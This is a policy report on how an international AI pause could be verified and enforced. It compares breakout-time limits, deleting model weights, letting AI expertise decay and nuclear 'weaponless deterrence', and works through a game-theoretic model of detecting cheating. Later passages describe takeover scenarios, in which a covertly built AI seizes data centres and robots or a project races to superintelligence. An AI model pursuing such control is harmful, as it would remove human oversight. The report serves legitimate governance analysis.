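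An essay that appeared online in September 2026, shortly before the Trump-Xi summit, proposed setting the limits of a pause by breakout time. The proposal followed the design of the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. States would permit only AI systems from which a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, which the essay defined as fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons.

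The author wanted institutions to have at least one year to react, and added a margin because AI progress is hard to predict. Institutions would still have time to act if an estimate of three years turned out to be one, but they might not if an estimate of one year turned out to be four months.

Existing models also bring full self-improvement closer, because researchers use them to build their successors. The author thought it was only one to two years away at the current pace, so the pause would have to start with models weaker than the most advanced ones. The author was inclined to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. If someone later leaked a more efficient method, the pause authority could order the deletion of another generation of models. Cutting the number of chips would also lengthen breakout time, so governments could permit stronger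 models if they allowed fewer chips. In the author's example, a pause that permits GPT-6 might be about as safe as one that permits only the weaker Fable 5.0 but allows twice as many chips.

By the author's figures, deletion alone would not delay a cheat by much. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled, were six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Adding that gap to the author's one or two years gives a delay of 18 to 32 months at the industry's pace before the pause. A cheat with fewer chips would take longer, but most of a safe margin would have to come from limits on chips.

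The essay's standard already assumes a skilled team. Deletion would take away a cheater's AI assistants and force it to repeat some expensive training, but the calculation does not rely on researchers forgetting anything. Of the two stronger proposals, only the one to disperse chipmakers depends on people losing their skills.

### Which steps need people to forget

The argument about falling chip requirements supports stopping research, but not letting expertise fade. Even a brilliant researcher doesn't reduce the number of chips anyone needs if they run no experiments and share no ideas. Stopping research would also prevent sudden jumps in efficiency, apart from the occasional idea that comes to someone who isn't looking for it.

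Deliberately letting AI expertise fade is best understood as insurance in case a research ban is evaded or collapses. A covert project needs recruits, and it will take longer to reach the banned capabilities if the best of them have not practised for a decade. That leaves more time to respond, unless detection is delayed by as much. If the deal broke down, both sides would have to rebuild their teams before they could race.

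This insurance is more vulnerable to cheating than the ban itself. Letting expertise fade protects both sides only if both lose it, and a state that plans to cheat has the strongest reason to keep it. Such a state can quietly keep a small team in practice while the honest side's skills fade, which makes it harder for the honest side to catch up after discovering the project.

AI systems might also make human skill unnecessary. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, most AI research done in secret needs both chips and human experts until AI systems become good enough at it, and after that it needs only chips. Breakout time would then hardly depend on how much people had forgotten. An agreement could try to keep AI systems below that point, for example by limiting code to 5% of a new model's training data and requiring the model to score poorly on tests of AI research.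 Governments would also have to deal with any model that was already good enough. A plan to let human expertise fade therefore makes little sense unless it includes something like the model deletion described in the essay.

### What it would cost the people affected

A research ban would end many careers even if nobody intended any loss of skill. Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had done nothing illegal and track their employment, and those researchers could face severe penalties if they went back to their old work. The drafters suggest that states consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher thought governments could also borrow methods the United States uses to stop intelligence and military staff from defecting to its enemies. He acknowledges in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier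 AI Research* that governments could misuse verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

It is also unclear whether American courts would allow such a ban. In his talk, Scher said banning research by default would violate the constitutional protection of speech. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists. In 1979, the government tried to use this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

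Governments could compensate people for lost income. But the programme for Soviet scientists is an awkward model for letting expertise fade, because it kept them in scientific work. Paying AI researchers to study drug discovery would be humane and would make them easier to monitor, but it would also preserve some of their skills. A government that wanted those skills to disappear would have to pay the researchers to do unrelated work.

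### Irreversible choices under uncertainty

Nobody knows how long a pause would need to last, so it is risky to destroy expertise that a later government might want. An agreement between the United States and China to permit a line of research again would not restore an experienced team. The drafters' conditions for ending the halt may include a strong field of alignment research with years of proven success and a closely monitored international development project. Both would need people who understand advanced AI.

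MIRI's drafters also argue that a long halt is the safer choice under uncertainty, because world leaders can shorten it if the problem turns out to be easier than expected, whereas nobody could undo the creation of a hostile superintelligence. This is a strong argument for stopping dangerous research early. But it justifies also destroying expertise only if the extra breakout time would noticeably reduce the chance that someone builds superintelligence, and none of these proposals estimates that reduction.

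The loss of expertise is probably reversible. A new generation could learn from old papers and its own experiments, and a team with the data, code and chips could train replacements for deleted models. Plan A's policy of publishing nearly everything would be harder to reverse, because a government cannot make the rest of the world forget a published method. Another commenter under the announcement criticised the plan for this reason. A government can rebuild a team over several years, but it might not have that long if the deal broke down suddenly.

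## The nuclear debate over the ability to rebuild weapons

Nuclear strategists faced the same choice long before anyone proposed an AI pause. If every state dismantled its nuclear weapons, the states that had built them could rebuild them. Some strategists thought this ability would keep the peace, because a state that cheated would expect its rivals to rearm as well. Others thought it would start a race to rearm in the first serious crisis.

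In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946. This early US plan would have put dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. The authority could not have defended a plant against the host country's army, so the drafters wanted to spread similar plants among the main powers. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, and no country would gain much by going first.

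### Weaponless deterrence

Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at The New Yorker, turned this thought into a full plan in *The Abolition* (1984). In the Library of America interview *Martin J. Sherwin*, the historian explains that Schell was answering complaints about his previous book, which had described nuclear war without offering a way to get rid of the weapons.

Schell thought earlier plans had failed because they needed a world government, which hardly anyone wanted. He argued that the knowledge of how to build a bomb, which nobody can erase, could deter cheating instead, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". If a state broke the treaty and built an arsenal, the states it threatened would build their own, and the balance of terror would return. A government that foresaw this would see no gain in cheating.

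Schell's treaty would therefore allow considerable preparations for making weapons and define how ready each state could be. This is the nuclear version of stewardship. As safeguards, each state's means of rearming would have to survive an attack by whoever rearmed first, and states could keep large, well-tested defences against the small, untested force that a cheat might build in secret. *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, a critique in The New Republic, found the plan impractical but gave Schell credit for putting disarmament before the defences, which would then have far fewer weapons to stop.

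Some opponents of nuclear weapons disliked the plan because it kept deterrence going, a complaint McFarlane (1984) made in a review of *The Abolition*. The disarmament scholar Harald Müller later worried that preserving the ability to rebuild also preserves institutions with an interest in never giving up that ability. This worry applies just as well to AI, since a laboratory that a government paid to stay ready for the next frontier training run would have the same interest.

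In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books in October 1984, a reader and Lord Zuckerman also disputed how quickly countries could rearm. The reader defended Schell's hope that they could do it in about a month. Zuckerman, who had reviewed Schell's book, replied that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of everything it had.

The strategist Michael Mazarr described a much faster version in his article *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and edited a book on the subject two years later. States would take their weapons apart, for example by removing the warheads from the missiles, but keep the parts. Each could then rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. A 1993 RAND study for the US Air Force described a slower and larger version, in which the major powers would keep a small number of real weapons and be able to rebuild hundreds more, perhaps one or two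 thousand, within months.

An AI pause could fall anywhere along this range. A state that kept its chips, methods and teams together would be in roughly the position Mazarr had in mind, while one left with only its experts would be closer to Zuckerman's case.

American governments have adopted a mild form of the idea. In its 2010 nuclear review, the Obama administration expected restored production plants to let the United States keep fewer warheads in reserve. Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, considers this a clear benefit whether or not full abolition is feasible. But the United States still relies mainly on finished weapons for deterrence, so the policy is weak evidence for Schell's claim that the ability to rebuild them is enough.

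### The race to rebuild

In 2007 and 2008, four American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, revived the campaign for a world without nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling (2009) complained that hardly anyone had asked whether such a world would be safer. He named Charles Glaser, who had written on the instability of small arsenals, as one of the few exceptions.

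Schelling argued that a state has the bomb, in the sense that matters, once it has the people, laboratories and equipment to make one. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army. It doesn't really, he wrote, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A disarmed world would still contain a dozen or so countries, each able to produce a certain number of weapons by a certain date.

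Schelling points out that enough plutonium for one weapon would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, so each government has probably hidden some bomb material and has to assume that the others have too. If a major war looks likely, each also has to assume that the others will start building weapons immediately, so it hurries to start as well.

The first country to rebuild would have a few weapons while nobody else had any, and it would have a reason to use that advantage before it disappeared. It could bomb a rival's laboratories and plants, or threaten to do so unless the rival stopped building and let inspectors search the country. Governments would understand this in peacetime, so they would keep their rebuilding plans ready to start immediately and prepare to attack each other's facilities, which is why Schelling wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis."

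War could break out even if no government wanted one, because each acts on what it fears the others will do. More trustworthy leaders would help only if their rivals could be sure they were trustworthy.

Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, had concluded in 1960 that a balance at moderate numbers of weapons might be more stable than one at zero, for a related reason. If a rival hid a few extra weapons, they would endanger a state with none far more than a state with a large arsenal. The Plan A team member's warning about a covert project with 100,000 chips rests on the same reasoning.

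The political scientist Kenneth Waltz rejected Schell's slogan, arguing that factories cannot deter factories because only finished weapons can deter. During the Cold War, forces able to survive a first strike and retaliate had removed the temptation to move first. Waltz thought virtual arsenals would bring back that temptation.

### Factories as targets

Ford's main addition to this argument is that dismantling a weapon creates more places where an attack could stop it from working. To stop a missile on a patrolling submarine, an enemy has to find and destroy the missile or the submarine, which is hard. If the warhead is in one store, the missile in another and the submarine in port, the enemy can attack any of the three, or the routes between them. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz proposed burying the facilities deep underground. Ford doubts that this would be enough, because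 the pieces would still have to be assembled into a working weapon after an attack.

Inspection adds to the danger of attack, since inspectors need an accurate list of facilities, which an attacker could use to choose targets. Mazarr acknowledged a fairly direct tradeoff between verification and protection, and was not sure anyone could resolve it.

Ford also expects an arms race in the speed of rebuilding. Countries would design simpler warheads, manufacture parts in advance and practise assembling them. They would start from unequal positions, since Russia, for example, can probably make far more plutonium cores a year than the United States. Ford finds it very hard to imagine a treaty that corrected this inequality, because rebuilding time depends on secret weapon designs, military procedures, environmental rules and how quickly a legislature acts. Teams that never rehearse would also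 lose skill, but a rehearsal during a tense month could be mistaken for actual rebuilding and set off the race.

### Replies to the race argument

Mazarr thought a race would be less dangerous than the critics feared, because states would be very unlikely to adopt a doctrine of launching weapons as they reassembled them. This offers little reassurance, because a government can easily change its doctrine, and one that was losing a war and briefly held the only nuclear weapons in the world would have a strong reason to do so.

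Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, argued that rearmament would happen gradually, and that forces already back on alert would make the later stages more stable. As Ford points out, Blair comes close to admitting that finished weapons provide more stability than dismantled ones.

*Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass 2009) challenged Schelling's assumption that nuclear weapons would be irresistible in a major crisis. It argued that states would be less inclined to race to rearm if they had agreed to disarm and could count on swift enforcement with conventional forces. That may be true when the cheat is a small country. According to the RAND study, a conventional attack could conceivably stop a state like North Korea, but it is very hard to imagine one stopping China or Russia. An AI pause would mainly bind the United States and China, and conventional enforcement would be least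 available against such powerful states.

George Perkovich and James Acton, whose *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008) started much of the later debate, questioned how long the ability to rebuild would last. They distinguished basic knowledge, which nobody can erase, from perishable skills such as machining the parts of an advanced weapon. They also questioned how long governments could keep skilled staff after abolition. If those skills fade, Schell's deterrent will weaken unless somebody pays to maintain it.

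Schelling mentioned a possible way out of a race, in which both sides would quickly negotiate a "rearmament agreement" and build small deterrent forces together, under the inspections already in place for disarmament. The AI equivalent would be to raise the capability limit jointly when the deal came under strain, much as Plan A would do on a schedule. This would work only if both sides could still build at a similar speed, because a country that had lost its teams would be agreeing to let the other pull ahead.

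### What happens if the knowledge fades

Some disarmament advocates liked weaponless deterrence because they expected it to fail. Governments would agree to disarm because they believed they could always rebuild their weapons. The skills to do so would then disappear unnoticed through neglect, leaving the nuclear powers permanently disarmed without having intended it.

Ford objected that countries would lose their skills at different rates, so one that kept them longer could gain a temporary monopoly. Mazarr considered this easy to solve, because a difference of a few hundred weapons would not let either side destroy the other's forces in a first strike. Ford answered that a few hundred weapons could matter a great deal, and that lost skills might delay a country's first weapon by months or years, as American laboratories' trouble remaking old components suggests. The delay is the more serious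 problem, because in a race that starts from zero, the date of the first weapon matters more than the eventual total.

How long a cheat would have an AI system to itself depends heavily on whether both sides have forgotten equally. In the invented example used earlier, the cheat needed 12 months to build the system covertly, and its rival took 7 months to notice and act. If the rival also needs 12 months to build it, the rival finishes in month 19, and the cheat has the system to itself for 7 months.

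| Time each side needs to build | Rival's response window before the cheat finishes | Time the cheat holds the system alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both need 12 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| Both need 18 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Cheat needs 12 months, rival needs 18 | 5 months | 13 months |

If both sides lose skill equally, the honest side has longer to stop the cheat, but the cheat's eventual monopoly lasts just as long. The extra time therefore helps the honest side only if it can respond through means such as sanctions, sabotage or military force, and not just by building the same thing. The United States and China would have such options under an AI pause because they would keep their conventional and nuclear forces. If only the honest side loses skill, it gains no time to respond and faces a monopoly almost twice as long.

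The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would do its own research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers and could redraw the line between safe and dangerous work. This was a compromise between keeping expertise and losing it. An AI agreement could likewise keep a shared team's skills current while national teams disbanded. But the shared team's members would presumably return home eventually and take their skills with them.

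### States that could build the bomb but had not

Many countries have been able to build nuclear weapons without having any. One count from the 1990s put the number as high as 40. Their experience gives some idea of the effects of this latent capability.

Japan seems to have gained from its latent nuclear capability. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the American security guarantee. Japan's foreign minister then said that his country was "absolutely not considering" nuclear weapons. Ford thinks Japan's obvious ability to build them made Washington more eager to reassure it. In this case, latent capability gave Japan leverage over an ally, which is different from deterring an enemy.

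India and Pakistan came closer to the situation Schell described. In 1993, the CIA's director, James Woolsey, said that both could assemble weapons within days, and that this differed very little from having them ready. Both armed openly in 1998, which Schell's system was supposed to prevent. The period before that doesn't show that equal latent capability keeps the peace for decades.

A country close to building a bomb can also come under pressure. Ford cites the long American struggles over the nuclear programmes of Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea as evidence that the prospect of a weapon alone can provoke other states as well as deter them.

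These cases show that governments react to what others could build, but there are too few of them to show how often latent capability prevents a war or a violation. Several countries also had nuclear weapons throughout, so the cases don't test the world without nuclear weapons that Schell and Schelling disagreed about.

### When equal capability would be stable

The two camps agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Schell insisted on protecting the means of rearming, and Mazarr thought unequal reaction times might be the most serious challenge to his own idea. Taken together, their arguments suggest that equal latent capability is stable if:

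- both sides need about the same time to rebuild;
- neither can destroy the other's means of rebuilding;
- each would notice early if the other started;
- nobody gains a decisive advantage by finishing first.

Several participants in the debate doubted that rival powers could ever meet such conditions. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control expert, thought the great powers would first have to trust each other far more. Ford observes that they might then no longer need the arrangement. Mazarr disagreed, arguing that states could accept virtual arsenals if their relations were roughly what they had been just after the Cold War.

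Writers on AI have borrowed selectively from nuclear strategy. The September 2026 essay on deleting models took its standard from the Iran deal, which did not aim to make rivals equal. Plan A's case for parity is closer to Schell's, because both rely on neither side being able to gain much from a sprint. Some nuclear specialists have turned to newer technologies. Gavin (2026) revisited Schelling's work on strategic stability to ask what the Cold War can teach about emerging technologies, and in 2025 Ford co-wrote an article on strategy in an arms race for superintelligence.

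Similar rebuilding times would be hard to arrange for AI. Publishing methods, as Plan A proposes, would bring the two countries' knowledge closer, but they would still differ in chips, power supply and experience of running the largest training jobs. The gap between them could also grow unnoticed because, although chips can be counted, nobody has a good way to measure how many months a team has lost by not practising.

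A state that wants to be able to rebuild AI can protect its code, model weights and experts more easily than its data centres and chip supply. It can store copies of the code and weights in many places, and its experts can move. Large data centres are fixed in place, and under a verified pause the other side's inspectors would know exactly where they were. The chip supply is even more exposed because so much of it depends on TSMC and ASML. In a crisis, an attacker could damage a rival's AI programme more by destroying a few buildings than by going after its researchers. Stewardship that covered only people would therefore leave a country's skilled teams without the hardware they need.

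Early detection depends both on the technical problem of finding hidden chips and training runs and on whether governments want to know about them. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, warned that leaders tend to explain away evidence of cheating when admitting it would force them into an unpleasant decision. He gave the example of Allied inspectors who ignored German violations of the Treaty of Versailles. If officially recognising a violation of an AI pause meant restarting the race, leaders would have a strong reason to ask for more evidence, and waiting for it would leave less time to respond.

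AI may differ most from nuclear weapons in how much a country gains by finishing first. The second country to build a bomb could hope to restore the balance, because even a small arsenal can do terrible damage if it survives an attack. But the first superintelligence might improve itself during the months before a rival built a second, and then the ability to catch up would deter very little. Existing nuclear forces might protect the slower side in the meantime, unless the new system could disable them. Nobody knows how large the advantage of finishing first would be, and the case for equal capability as a deterrent depends on it more than on any of the other conditions.

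Some states might cheat even if it gave them only a modest advantage, because their rivals' response would not remove their reason for cheating. Ford gives the example of a country that wants nuclear weapons because its neighbour has a much stronger army. That country might prefer both sides having the bomb to neither having it. A government that wanted advanced AI to rescue its economy or make up for a weak military could likewise decide to break the pause even if it fully expected everyone else to follow.

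## Time to detect and answer a violation

The threat of a response deters cheating only if the response can come in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how much time there would be to respond and how that changes during a pause. The paper models a leading country and a follower whose AI is six months behind. Both stop improving their systems, and then one secretly starts again.

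The follower can progress by doing its own research and by absorbing methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast when the leader is far ahead, because there is a lot to copy, and slows as the follower gets closer. A follower that continues after the leader has halted therefore closes most of the gap quickly, then slows down because it has to work out the rest itself. In Gan's example, it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

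The 12 months a follower needs to catch up shrink as the pause goes on. In the model, the two countries' computing power doubles every six months, even though neither uses it to build stronger AI. A follower that starts cheating later therefore starts with the same AI capabilities but more computing power. After one year of the pause it could catch up in 8.61 months, and after two years in 5.74. The gap between the two countries' best models stays the same during the pause, so comparing them would not reveal the shorter catch-up time.

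### The model in equations

In the simplest version, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap G each month:

follower's speed = a + δG

If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of copied to original progress at the halt. A follower that had been keeping pace was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing T by that lag gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u, which is about 2 when u is 3.9. In the fuller version, the follower's research also speeds up as its chips multiply and its AI improves, and copying accounts for 81% of its progress at the start.

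Gan then adds a game. Each country decides whether to accept monitoring, which costs money, and whether to cheat. Monitoring detects cheating at random times, at an average rate of m detections a month. If detection comes in time, the other country restarts and the two race openly. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats.

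A finding comes in time if the leader can still restart before the follower draws level. The deadline for detection, w, is therefore

w = catch-up time − time needed to restart

Gan calls this the response window, but it includes the months that pass before anyone notices the cheat, whereas the response window defined earlier is what remains after detection. Cheating does not pay as long as

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383

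The fraction compares what a successful cheat gains over an open race with what a compliant country gains over one. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to its gain of 1.5 from cooperating. Gan sets the price at 27 for each unit of m, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only while

w ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

For a pause planned to last 36 months, with no delay in restarting, the model gives these results:

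| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Can the agreement hold? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than either country gains by cooperating, so both would rather race.

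### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan chose most of these numbers for illustration. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and no evidence guides the choice of how much the two countries value survival and control. The dates also change greatly with the inputs. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. If it costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8, when the game stops applying because the scheduled restart is closer than the time a cheater would need to catch up. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement fails at month 10.9.

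If chips keep accumulating and everything else stays the same, a pause gets harder to defend against violations the longer it lasts. That trend is more believable than any specific date.

An agreement can slow this down by making cooperation more valuable. Gan considers a clause that commits both countries to the same amount of safety research, verified by inspectors. In the simulation, this cuts the chance of a catastrophe during a 36-month pause that both countries comply with by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. A similar cut to the risk in the game makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the agreement holds until month 25.5. The clause would need competent safety researchers in both countries, which is a reason to preserve at least that part of the workforce.

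Even when the agreement holds, deterrence in the model is weak. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what the two countries would be willing to pay for. A government that thinks a single successful breakout could end in disaster would want a much higher chance of catching a cheat than the model requires.

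The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the simulated scenario, an open race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join the race, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk of catastrophe in a race, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

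Gan also has to assume that falling behind for a while is a serious loss. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader but then has nobody left to copy, so it must rely on its own research, which is only about an eighth as fast as the leader's. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. It can do this only if its teams are still good after three idle years, and engineered decay would make that doubtful.

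### Closer rivals have less time

Stewardship aims to keep the two sides roughly equal, but in the model this makes the follower harder to deter. A follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's standard price the agreement could not start. It could start if monitoring cost half as much, because the minimum would then fall to 3.45 months.

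A follower that does not depend on copying makes progress through its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes and speeds up with every new chip. Gan also tests followers that depend partly on copying. When copying accounts for 61% of the follower's initial progress, the agreement lasts until month 8.0, and when it accounts for 41%, only until month 2.5.

If the two countries are also equal in capability, a cheat is ahead from the first day and has no one to catch up to. Gan asks instead how big a lead would be decisive. An agreement between equals can last until month 12.4 if a breakout has to gain 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, but it never starts if six months is enough. This is a version of the nuclear strategists' question about how much a country gains by finishing first, in terms that someone could at least try to estimate.

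But in Gan's model, the agreement lasts longer when both countries have equal prospects in an open race. The standard case gives each country half of the control at stake. If the leader expected 60% of it, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more reason to gamble, and the agreement would fail at month 2.9 instead of 18.9. A treaty would ideally give both sides equal prospects without giving the follower the means to catch up quickly. It's hard to see how, since equal prospects would depend mostly on equal chips and equally skilled teams.

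Plan A's defenders could reply that its inspections and published research would make monitoring much cheaper, and Gan's figures show that cheap monitoring can make up for a short deadline. The defenders would still have to show that the saving is large enough. Publishing methods also makes copying easier, which would tend to shorten the catch-up time. In the model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens that time from 12 to 14.9 months.

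A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A raised a similar problem with another arrangement, in which Chinese and American officials would sit in each other's laboratories but publish nothing. If researchers there discovered an extremely efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know about it and either could use it in secret. The deal would then survive only if each government was too afraid of the technology to use it even when the other could not see. Meeting that condition is much harder than agreeing to the treaty.

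### Adding the time to rebuild lost skills

Gan's model doesn't include fading expertise, but it does include a delay in restarting. At the standard price of monitoring, the agreement ends at month 18.9 with no delay, month 14.8 with a one-month delay, and month 10.9 with a two-month delay. These figures assume that only the honest side is slow, whereas fading expertise would also slow the side that cheats.

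The following example, made up for this report, combines Gan's catch-up times with two invented numbers: six months for a team that has lost its skills to rebuild them, and two months for a country to organise sanctions or an attack. The follower decides to cheat 12 months into the pause.

If nobody has lost any skill, the follower starts at once and catches up in 8.6 months. If both sides have lost skill, the follower first spends six months retraining. It then starts catching up in month 18, which takes another 7.1 months, for a total of 13.1 months. The six months of retraining delay the cheat by only 4.5 months because more chips arrive in the meantime.

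| Who has lost the skills | Follower catches up after | Detection deadline if the answer is a restart | Detection deadline if the answer is sanctions or force |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither side | 8.6 months | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Both sides | 13.1 months | 7.1 months | 11.1 months |
| Only the honest side | 8.6 months | 2.6 months | 6.6 months |

If expertise decays on both sides, a country that would answer a violation with sanctions or force has an extra 4.5 months to detect it. A country that would answer by restarting has 1.5 months less, because it must also retrain before it can respond. In Gan's game, where the answer is always a restart, six months of mutual decay would end the agreement six months sooner, at month 12.9.

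Whether the decay of expertise helps therefore depends on how the honest side would respond to a violation. Sanctions don't require AI engineers, but they would have to stop the project, not just punish the violator. A strike on a data centre could stop it, but governments would be extremely reluctant to bomb a nuclear power. If the only response Washington or Beijing would make is to restart its own AI development, decay on both sides weakens the agreement slightly, while decay on only one side ruins it.

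If expertise decays in only one country, that country's threat to restart also becomes less believable. With Gan's payoffs, a country gains from restarting only if it expects to win more than a third of the control at stake. A country whose teams had broken up while its rival's stayed in practice might expect less than that. It would then prefer to wait even after detecting a violation, and its rival could foresee this, so better monitoring would not make the threat more believable.

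Limiting chips helps the honest side more than eroding skills does. The catch-up time shrinks in the model only because computing power grows, so if a treaty stopped that growth from the start, the catch-up time would stay constant. It would also be longer than Gan's figure of 12 months, which counts the chips the follower adds while catching up. Even halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3 months. The honest side would keep its trained teams and could restart as fast as before. The MIRI draft's optional cap on chip production would have some of this effect, as long as nobody improved the methods in secret.

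### A secret team when everyone else has stopped

The best argument in the Plan A discussion against letting expertise decay is the team member's warning that a covert project with 100,000 chips would matter far more in a world that had given up AI development. The warning was about chips and methods, but it also applies to people. While thousands of researchers work near the frontier in public, a hidden team of a few hundred is unlikely to get far ahead, and others would probably understand what it had built. If everyone else lost the skill over ten years, the hidden team could be the only people able to do the work, and its rivals might not even recognise the signs of it. Decay would then make a covert project more valuable, although the project would also take longer to assemble.

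The commenter who had proposed dismantling the chip industry was not persuaded. The commenter argued that governments that had blown up their own chipmaking machines would obviously be serious, so neither the United States nor China would want to attempt a violation. The commenter put the chance of spies finding a project that size at better than 70%, and expected someone to bomb it once it was found. The commenter also believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use, so a project that could not buy new ones would gradually lose computing power.

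The commenter's best point was that a secret team could do more with its result under Plan A. In a world with little computing power and few robots, an AI smarter than anyone else's would still need factories, which other countries would notice. Plan A's world would be full of data centres and robots, and a secretly built AI might get control of a few percent of them, somewhere hard to bomb, and use them to win. An open frontier therefore makes it harder for a secret team to get ahead, but leaves far more data centres and robots for its AI to use if it does.

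Another participant objected that fear would not stop governments from cheating. Each can gain power by building AI somewhat stronger than is best for everyone. If both fear AI, they will set a lower limit but still have a reason to exceed it. The commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. Despite the force of the original argument, the Plan A team member did not think it was obvious which world would be safer.

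How much a secret team could do depends mostly on how many chips it has. Another member of the Plan A team estimates, as a median, that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. One reader worked out from the scenario that such a project would reach superintelligence only around 2044, compared with about 2031 in an open race, and asked why a year of work should take more than ten. The reply was that computing power drives progress and a covert project would have far less of it. In Gan's model, the follower secretly runs its whole normal programme and only has to reach a frontier that already exists, so it needs months instead of years. If a treaty's inspectors could miss only 0.5% of the chips, there would be much more time to detect and answer a violation than Gan's dates suggest.

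### The odds that the deal breaks down

The Plan A team thinks the agreement is more likely to collapse than to be overtaken by a secret project. The author who estimated the odds of a great future cites a colleague's figure of about 50% for the chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously decline within ten years. That author puts the chance that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force everyone's hand, at about 20%, and considers a covert project's success about 1.3 times as bad as a breakdown, which is not enough to make it the bigger risk. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives the team's figure for a breakdown or serious decline as roughly 48%.

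If the yearly risk is constant, a 50% chance of breakdown per decade is about 6.7% a year. A pause would then have a one in four chance of lasting 20 years and a one in eight chance of lasting 30. This is a serious problem for any plan to wait for a generation. But the estimate is a judgment about one design, and it counts serious decline as well as collapse. The yearly risk might also fall once both governments got used to the arrangement, or rise as chips accumulated or new leaders came to power.

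If the main danger is that the agreement breaks down openly, there is a stronger case for letting expertise decay than Gan's model suggests. Nobody has to detect a secret violation, and a slow restart is good for everyone if it is equally slow on both sides. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry thought it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild it and train frontier systems again, and that governments could use those years to revive the deal. Most of that time would be spent replacing the machines and relearning how to make chips. AI researchers could probably retrain while they waited for the chips, so eroding their skills as well might not lengthen the delay.

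Plan A has the opposite problem, because it lets computing power and published methods grow throughout the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this build-up to dry fuel. During the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and software to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. A single secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week, so anyone who feared a rival was about to try would be tempted to go first. If the deal collapsed openly, the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A.

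If a breakout takes only one week, inspectors cannot detect it early enough to be useful. Forethought adds that this drawback matters little to someone who is already very pessimistic about AI takeover without a deal. For anyone more optimistic, it is a strong reason to limit what people can build up during the agreement.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Plan A responds to the build-up by making the new chips easy to destroy. All parties could wreck the data centres built after the deal, which Plan A calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal broke down, neither country could defend its data centres, but each could destroy its own before the other seized them. The plan also includes kill switches held by the rival country.

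Each country would put its new data centres next to its rival, where they would be easier to attack than at home. The owner would then have every reason to destroy them itself, and nobody would have to fire a missile. If the data centres were at home, the two countries might fight over them, one side might manage to keep its own, or both might decide they had too much to lose by destroying them. Afterwards, both countries would fall back on reserves of chips agreed in advance, which would be smaller than the stock they had built up and would roughly preserve the balance from before the deal.

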